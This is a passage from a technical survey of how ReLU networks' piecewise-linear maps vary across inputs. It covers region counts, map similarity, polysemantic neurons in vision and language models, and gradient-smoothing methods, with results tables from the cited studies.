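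The paper then compares pairs of networks in which one was expected to be more nonlinear, for example because it had to memorise wrong labels. The table shows the share of loops on which each measure was higher for that network, averaged over three training runs on CIFAR-10.

| More nonlinear network, compared with | VGG: deviation | VGG: regions | ResNet: deviation | ResNet: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
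| 20% wrong labels, compared with correct labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| All labels random, compared with correct labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No data augmentation, compared with augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| Trained without augmentation, compared with untrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

Data augmentation adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. Deviation gave the expected result almost every time, while the number of regions sometimes gave the opposite result. Within a single network, loops that crossed more regions hardly bent more than others. The average rank correlation between deviation and the number of regions ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

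The result most relevant to coverage comes from ResNets of eight widths, all trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Width, the number of filters in the first group of layers, ranged from 1 to the standard 64. The number of regions rose steadily with width. Deviation was low up to a width of 4 and peaked at 16, where the network first fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and made the most errors on test images. Deviation and test error both fell in wider networks, even though these also fitted every label. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the extra regions in the widest networks have increasingly similar maps.

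This is one explanation, but low deviation doesn't require similar maps. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 over a distance of 1 has a deviation of 0.25 if it has one tooth and 0.0025 if it has 100, although neighbouring slopes are opposites in both cases. Deviation also depends only on how the output changes along the path, so differences between maps in other directions don't affect it. And it grows in proportion to the outputs, so a network with smaller outputs has lower deviation without being any closer to linear. The experiment shows that tens of thousands of regions can add very little bending to the outputs along a path, but it doesn't show how different the full maps are.

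### Similarity among close neighbours

Zhang and Wu compared the directions of neighbouring maps. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, either plain, with batch normalisation or with dropout. All were between 97.5% and 98.3% accurate on test images, but their regions differed considerably.

Zhang and Wu searched along 100 random directions from each of 1,000 test images, up to a distance of 0.2, and picked one point in each new region they found. At each point they calculated the gradient of the difference between the two largest outputs, which shows how to change the image to alter the network's decision. They measured the cosine similarity between this gradient and the one at the original image. The similarity was generally high, and batch normalisation reduced it slightly. In smaller convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, both batch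 normalisation and dropout reduced it.

The distance of 0.2 is very short. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so spreading a change of 0.2 evenly over all 784 pixels alters each by about 0.007, roughly one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. A person couldn't tell these neighbours from the original. The search also followed directions that initially left the differences between outputs unchanged, so it avoided the changes that most directly affect the decision. Zhang and Wu add that, according to earlier work by Balduzzi and colleagues, the similarity falls quickly as networks become deeper, until the gradients resemble white noise.

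They also measured how far each test image's region extends. For each of the ten digits, they found the point in the region that the network would most confidently assign to that digit, then recorded the distance from the test image to the farthest of these points. They counted how many digits the network would actually predict somewhere in the region.

| Average per test image | Learning rate | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
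|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the farthest point | 0.001 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 25.3 |
| Distance to the farthest point | 0.0001 | 23.8 | 7.6 | 25.4 |
| Digits predicted in the region | 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Digits predicted in the region | 0.0001 | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |

Two images can be at most 56 apart on this scale, so a region can stretch across almost half of the input space. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that the nearest boundary in a network of this size is usually less than 0.001 away, so the regions must be extremely long in some directions and extremely thin in others. The distance between two inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether they share a map, since even a change too small to see can cross several boundaries.

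Batch normalisation made regions smaller and brought the hidden units' directions closer to perpendicular. Dropout narrowed regions mainly near the boundaries between predicted classes, and it made the units' directions more similar. The training method can therefore change how well a given sample of inputs covers a unit's maps, even when the networks are equally accurate.

### From training images to test images

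A sample has to represent the maps at many different images, and examining the neighbours of one image reveals little about the maps at the others. *TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) compares maps across whole datasets. Its algorithm writes a network as the difference between two maxima of affine functions, the form used by Lezeau and colleagues, and extracts the affine functions that apply at the training images.

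*Network Parameterisation and Activation Functions in Deep Learning* (Trimmel, 2023) reports that, in the experiments, training and test images nearly all lay in different regions, and the maps of different regions were not close in either Euclidean distance or angle. A network's success on new images therefore can't come from applying almost the same map to them as to some training image.

This fits the high similarity Zhang and Wu found. If each boundary turns a map by about 2.6 degrees, as in the example with 500 active units, 35 boundaries that all turn it the same way would make it perpendicular to the original. Two photographs can have far more boundaries between them.

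Trimmel and colleagues also built a reduced function from the extracted terms, with one region for each training image. It matches the original network on all the training images, so its accuracy on test images measures how well maps from a sample can replace the rest. Fully connected networks kept their accuracy fairly well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but convolutional networks lost a lot of accuracy. The difference remained when the two kinds of network had the same number of units in each layer. The convolutional network also seemed to have more regions, and its linear terms were more diverse.

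The maps may be diverse partly because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. If an object moves a few pixels, much of the map may move with it, and the original and shifted maps can be far apart in Euclidean distance even if they differ mostly in position. Aligning the maps before comparing them, as Keshishian and colleagues did for shifts in time, would show how much of the diversity comes from position.

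The results for convolutional networks look worse than those of Sattelberg and colleagues, whose small convolutional network lost little accuracy when enough average maps replaced the real ones. But Sattelberg and colleagues used the full network to choose each replacement, whereas the reduced function of Trimmel and colleagues selects among the extracted terms by taking maxima, without using the original network. Its loss of accuracy could therefore come from selecting an unsuitable map even when a suitable one is available. The procedure of Sattelberg and colleagues is the more relevant test for learning what a unit's maps look like, because it tests whether the collection contains a good substitute.

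Sattelberg and colleagues also found that a single affine transformation could convert the maps of one network into those of another trained on the same digits and preserve most of the accuracy. This suggests that the arrangement of the maps depends partly on the task and not only on the particular training run.

### Fewer boundaries and shorter maps near the data

These direct comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used small networks. More recent work has studied how densely boundaries are packed around the data. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a network's local complexity as the average density of its boundaries at inputs drawn from the data. To avoid dependence on the exact position of each boundary, they add a little random noise to the biases and average over it. The result is approximately a sum over all hidden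 units of the average value of

‖uₖ(x)‖ · ρₖ(x),

counting only inputs where unit k has an open path to the output. Here ‖uₖ(x)‖ is the length of the unit's effective map, and ρₖ(x) is the probability density with which the noise puts the unit's boundary exactly at x. It is largest when the pre-activation is near zero. The length matters because a unit with a longer map has a pre-activation that changes faster, so a short step is more likely to reach its boundary.

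Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity sets an upper limit on the average length of the output's effective map, apart from some correction terms. In a network with four 200-unit layers trained on 1,000 MNIST images, both quantities fell late in training, and the network became harder to fool with adversarial inputs. The two don't always fall together, because the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a signal, which changes during training.

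Two maps with lengths of at most L can't be more than 2L apart, so short maps are close in Euclidean distance, but they can still point in different directions. For example, the maps (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart but perpendicular, and they would look like two different templates if scaled to show direction. A drop in local complexity therefore means that a sample misses fewer boundaries near the data, but it doesn't show that the maps on either side of a boundary look alike.

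Patel and Montúfar also measure the local rank of a layer, which is the number of independent directions among its units' effective maps at one input. They prove that low local ranks limit local complexity. The effective map of a unit in the next layer combines these directions, so when gates in the layer switch nearby, the map can change only within them. If the local rank is small, the map's variation around an input is confined to a few directions, however many boundaries there are.

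*Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) makes the stronger claim that rectifier networks learn an implicit linear model. A modified backward pass approximately recovers that model's decision boundary, and in several networks trained on ImageNet it produces detailed pictures of recognisable features. If so, much of the variation among raw maps could be a disturbance around a simpler common structure. But because the backward pass is modified, the pictures are not the network's effective maps, and their clarity doesn't measure how similar those maps are.

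### Comparing held-out maps with collected ones

Almost all of this evidence concerns network outputs, and a hidden unit's maps could vary more or less than an output's. A hidden unit has fewer gates below it, which should make its maps vary less. But training pushes a classifier's outputs to stay steady around the training images, and it doesn't directly do the same for hidden units. Zhang and Wu did measure angles involving hidden units, but they compared different units at one image rather than one unit at different images.

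The question can be settled for a particular unit with the maps already collected:

1. Set aside some inputs, keeping all the data from one recording or person together. Compute the unit's maps for these held-out inputs and for the rest.
2. Draw a small sample from the rest, say 250 inputs. For each held-out map, find the nearest map in the sample and record the distance, divided by the length of the held-out map. Record the cosine as well.
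3. Repeat with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 inputs, and plot how the distances change.

The largest comparison is between 1,000 held-out maps and 4,000 collected ones, each with 2,304 weights. It takes about 9 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds.

Suppose the sample in the worked example contains every map except (2, −2), which applies at the held-out input (1, −1). The nearest collected map is (1, −3). The distance between the two maps is 1.41, half the length of the held-out map, although their cosine similarity is 0.89. With the collected map and its bias, the predicted pre-activation at the held-out input is 5.5, but the true value is 4.5. This prediction error is worth recording too, since two pieces can have similar maps but different effective biases.

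How the distance falls as the sample grows is as informative as its final value. If the maps vary smoothly in d independent directions, the distance to the nearest one in a sample of n inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many inputs if d is 1, but 128 times as many if d is 7, the average number of patterns that accounted for most of the variation in the ferret neurons' maps. The distance may therefore almost stop falling while it is still large, even though the sample hasn't found everything, because the maps vary in too many directions for a larger sample to help much. Describing the patterns is then more practical than collecting more maps.

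Two comparisons help judge whether a distance is small. The first is with the distance from each held-out map to the average of the collected maps. If the nearest collected map is hardly closer than this average, the individual maps add little beyond their average. The second is with the same curve for an untrained copy of the network, which shows how much similarity comes from the architecture alone.

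The check also gives a more useful version of the Good–Turing estimate, which can be close to 100% simply because no two maps are identical. One can choose a tolerance, such as 10% of a map's length, and count the held-out maps that are farther than this from every collected map. Their share of the held-out maps estimates the chance that the next input from the same source will have a map that differs from all the collected ones by more than the tolerance. The held-out inputs with the largest distances are worth inspecting separately, because rare cases may have little effect on an average. For example, if 1% of faces have maps unlike any in the collection, they will barely change the median distance, but they may all be faces in profile or faces with glasses.

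## Whether different maps mean different features

Even when a unit's maps fall into groups so distinct that the maps of new inputs fall into the same ones, it may be unclear what the groups mean. The unit may detect one feature under varying conditions, as Montúfar and colleagues concluded about their face units, or it may respond to several unrelated features. The variation may also have no consistent meaning.

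### Three explanations for the same groups

Consider a second-layer unit with four inputs and the pre-activation

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₃ − x₄) − 1.

The unit's map is (1, −1, 0, 0) when only the first gate is on and (0, 0, 1, −1) when only the second is on. If most inputs in the sample switch on exactly one gate, k-means with k = 2 will find these two groups.

If the inputs are four pixels in a row, both maps are the same template, a bright pixel followed by a darker one, in two positions. The unit detects an edge and is invariant to where the edge lies. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ are a person's weight this year and last year, and x₃ and x₄ are their rent in the same two years. The unit then responds to weight gain and to rent increases, which have little to do with each other.

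The function, the gates and the maps are the same in both cases, so the maps alone can't distinguish invariance from a mixture of unrelated features. Telling them apart requires knowing what the inputs represent or how later layers use the unit's output. For example, if a later layer predicts stress, weight gain and rent increases may both be signs of stress.

Groups of maps can also be perfectly distinct without corresponding to different features. Suppose a unit has one input, x, and its pre-activation is x plus a small zigzag that rises with a slope of 3 over a distance of 0.01, falls with a slope of −3 over the next 0.01, and repeats. The unit's map is 4 where the zigzag rises and −2 where it falls. A sample of inputs gives two tight groups of about equal size, but an input's group depends only on whether its second decimal digit is even or odd, and the zigzag never adds more than 0.03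 to the response.

Looking at the inputs in each group helps identify cases like this one. A person could sort images by the position of an edge without seeing any maps, but the inputs in the zigzag's two groups don't differ in any interesting way. An untrained copy of the network is again a useful baseline, because groups in its maps can't reflect anything learned.

A researcher can tell an invariant unit from a mixed one by switching the unit off and seeing what goes wrong in later layers. Removing an edge detector should cause similar errors wherever the edge lies, while removing a unit that responds to both dogs and mazes should impair recognition of dogs in one group of images and mazes in the other. The mixed unit passes on a single number whether the image shows a dog or a maze, so later layers must use other units to tell them apart.

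A single group of maps doesn't always mean a single feature either. A first-layer unit with weights (1, 1) has only one map, but a large value of either input can switch it on, and the two inputs may measure unrelated things. Keshishian and colleagues found a single cluster at most auditory sites, but such a site could still respond to several features.

### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Researchers call a hidden unit, or neuron, polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited polysemantic neurons as a reason to doubt that neurons are a natural unit for human understanding. One example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

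Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, tried to split such neurons into simpler ones. They assumed that each feature reaches a polysemantic neuron through its own set of lower units, called a circuit. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet images that activated it most strongly and estimated how much each unit in the layer below contributed:

contribution of a lower unit = its activation × the gradient of the neuron with respect to that activation.

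They then used k-means to group the 100 lists of contributions, usually into two clusters. Each cluster centre defines a "virtual" neuron, and a new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose centre is nearest to the image's list.

Grouping contributions can give different results from grouping maps, because a contribution also depends on how active the lower unit is. For the unit with weights (1, 1), the inputs (5, 0) and (0, 5) share a map, but their contributions are (5, 0) and (0, 5), which k-means would separate. PURE can therefore find a mixture that wouldn't show up in a collection of maps. It would also separate the two edge positions in the four-input example, so someone still has to judge whether the groups are different features.

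Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responded most strongly to two groups of images, lipsticks and boars. Another neuron responded to white spots, either on dark round objects or on birds' wings. This could count as one feature in two settings. Other neurons seemed to respond to a single subject, such as lines or coral.

To test the groups more systematically, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that gives similar images similar lists of numbers. Images within a PURE group were more alike, and images in different groups less alike, than in groups made by clustering the activations of the neuron's whole layer. The results were similar with three, four or five clusters. Whole-layer activations reflect everything in the image. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they changed with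 the presence of airplanes or boats, which were irrelevant to the neuron's response. The same weakness may affect the groups of Nguyen and colleagues, who also described images by the activations of a whole layer.

This is good evidence that some neurons receive different visual content through different lower units. It is weaker evidence about how common mixtures are, because k-means also splits a neuron with one feature, and the 100 strongest images leave out most of what a neuron responds to. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they use CLIP's judgments in place of human ones.

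### Studies of neurons' roles in 2026

Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons mixing unrelated features are less common in language models than researchers had believed. The studies examine what makes neurons fire and what their output does, rather than collections of input maps, so they provide evidence about how often a unit has several features, but not about how many maps it applies.

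In many current language models, a neuron passes one weighted sum through Swish and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be positive or negative. Researchers often study the two signs, or poles, separately. The neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles appeared to have one main job, about 7% two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By contrast, when Anthropic studied a small one-layer model in 2023, the rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most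 generous measure.

Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and warns that its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Errors can also make neurons look less coherent than they are. An automated tool reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

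According to Cammarata, most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Because different words activate the neuron in each case, maps collected on such texts could form separate groups. Only the neuron's history would connect these groups, which would be neither one feature under varying conditions nor an arbitrary mixture.

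Cammarata argues against superposition, the theory that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. If one neuron computes A + B and another computes A − B, each responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

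Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, come closest to grouping a unit's maps. They trace how earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, then cluster these subcircuits into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

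These descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's selected expert blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model can therefore have a sparser code and still have many more neurons to explain. Neither the share nor the number of neurons needed shows how many features a neuron has.

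Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features. They found that neurons were just as sparse a basis, and they used neurons to trace circuits that affect the model's behaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked mainly at what neurons add to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

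One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how this differs from studying inputs. It adds the name "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. Although its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, the neuron has a single role when judged by its output, like the unit that combined weight gain and rent increases into a sign of stress.

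The 1% figure measures only what neurons contribute, so some neurons may still have unrelated inputs. But the contributions have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that adding neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

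### When the region is too small to matter

A more basic objection is that an effective map may be weak evidence about features. The map is exact only within its region, and the nearest boundary is usually far closer to the input than any other ordinary image is. In the zigzag example, raising x by 1 raises the response by 1, but the two maps predict a rise of 4 and a fall of 2. With thousands of pixels, local slopes like these can make a map look like noise even if the unit responds to something simple.

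Satkiewicz describes a case in which switching one gate changes most of a map. In a version with four inputs, two first-layer units have the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), and a later unit subtracts the second output from the first. At (0.1, 0, 0, 5), both gates are on, so the later unit's map is (0, 0, 0, 1). At (−0.1, 0, 0, 5), the second gate is off, so the map is (1, 1, 1, 1). The response only falls from 5.0 to 4.9, but the cosine between the maps is 0.5. Clustering the maps could therefore put two almost identical inputs in different groups.

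How much this matters depends on whether the jumps cancel over many boundaries. In the zigzag example, the slope changes by −6 at one boundary and by +6 at the next, so the jumps cancel. In the four-input edge detector, the map changes once and stays changed however far the edge moves into the second position. Both kinds of jump can be the same size, so a researcher has to look beyond the nearest boundary to tell them apart.

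One solution, called SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient over many copies of the input with a little random noise added. This average equals the gradient of the unit's average response to the noisy copies. In the zigzag example, averaging the slope over all points within 0.1 of an input gives exactly 1, because that interval contains ten complete teeth. This average slope correctly predicts the effect of raising x by 1, but not the effect of a change of 0.001, where the true slope is 4 or −2.

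A researcher could also use the average map to test for meaningless groups, by recomputing the groups with gradually more noise. The zigzag's groups merge with very little noise, while the edge detector's groups stay separate until the noise is large enough to switch its gates.

Averaging the maps from noisy copies of an input no longer gives an exact formula for the response at that input. It also requires choosing the amount of noise, which can itself change what a network does. The denoising networks of Mohan and colleagues averaged pixels over wider areas as noise increased. With 50 noisy copies of each image, computing 4,000 maps takes 200,000 backward passes.

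Averaging over different inputs can fail too. Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which averages gradient matrices over many text positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average. They cluster the model's activations, fit a separate matrix to each cluster, and combine the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. In early results, the new lens identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

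### Softening the gates

Satkiewicz's excitation pullback, proposed in 2025, needs only one backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, but in the backward pass each gate takes a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the pre-activation z. The original version uses sigmoid(z/0.3). A later version uses the probability that the gate would be on if Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ were added to z. A barely active unit therefore contributes less to the map than it would with an on/off gate, and a unit just below its threshold also contributes.

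In the example with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), the second unit's pre-activation is 0.1 at one input and −0.1 at the other. With τ = 0.3, its softened gate is 0.63 at the first input and 0.37 at the second. The softened maps are then (0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 1) and (0.63, 0.63, 0.63, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.97 instead of 0.5.

The softened map no longer reproduces the response exactly. At the first input it gives 5.04 instead of 5.0, and errors can build up over many layers. It can also differ from the average map over nearby inputs, because it multiplies the softened gates along a path as if they switched independently. If two gates on a path are each on half the time but never together, the true average for the path is zero, while softening gives 0.25.

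The later version of Satkiewicz's work compares these methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the image, and maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Faithfulness correlation compares the weight a map gives to groups of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels. VGG is a convolutional network, and PVT is a transformer for images.

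| Network and measure | Ordinary gradient | Averaged over noisy copies | Softened gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, infidelity (lower is better) | 100.1 | 52.0 | 16.3 |
| VGG, maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.898 | 0.781 | 0.212 |
| VGG, faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.457 | 0.513 | 0.606 |
| PVT, infidelity | 8.9 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| PVT, maximum sensitivity | 1.034 | 0.569 | 1.066 |
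| PVT, faithfulness correlation | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.119 |

Softening helped greatly in VGG but much less in PVT, where averaging produced the more stable maps. The scores varied widely between images, and all of them concern class outputs. The same backward pass can start from a hidden unit, but these experiments don't show whether softening would make a hidden unit's maps more informative.

### Changing the input along a map

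The most direct way to test whether a group of maps describes a unit's behaviour is to change inputs as the maps suggest:

1. Take held-out inputs from one group, and choose the real map nearest the group's centre. Call it v.
2. Move each input a distance t in the direction of v. Use a range of distances, from less than the width of a region to the typical distance between two real inputs.
3. Compare the change in the unit's pre-activation with the predicted change, t·‖v‖.
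4. Repeat with the other groups' maps, the average of all the maps, and random directions.

If v is the input's own map, the algebra guarantees success for the smallest steps, so only larger steps are informative. Each zigzag map is accurate only up to the next bend, which is at most 0.01 away. At (3, 0, 0, 1), the four-input unit has the map (1, −1, 0, 0) and a pre-activation of 2. Adding this map to the input gives (4, −1, 0, 1) and raises the pre-activation to 4, as predicted. Adding the other group's map, (0, 0, 1, −1), has no effect for the first half of the step, but then the second gate switches on and the pre-activation rises to 3. The unit can therefore respond to either template, regardless of which is active at the start.

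This test can expose meaningless groups, but it can't distinguish an edge in two positions from weight gain and rent, because the numbers are the same in both cases. A successful prediction also doesn't show that the unit responds to anything visible, because an adversarial change that looks like noise could pass the test too.

Satkiewicz ran a related test on class outputs, moving images along their softened maps in steps of length 20, up to a total distance of 100. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that distance is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is far beyond a typical region. The changes contained recognisable features of the target class, whereas those made with ordinary gradients contained barely discernible ones. This supports the idea that softened maps describe larger changes better, but the comparison is based on how the pictures look,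 not on whether the response changed by the predicted amount.

Changing real features is also useful, for example by moving an edge in a photograph while keeping everything else the same. Tigges and colleagues did something similar with language. A model given only a neuron's description wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such a test should cover each group separately. One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, and a test using only text about Colorado could succeed without revealing the tornado mode.
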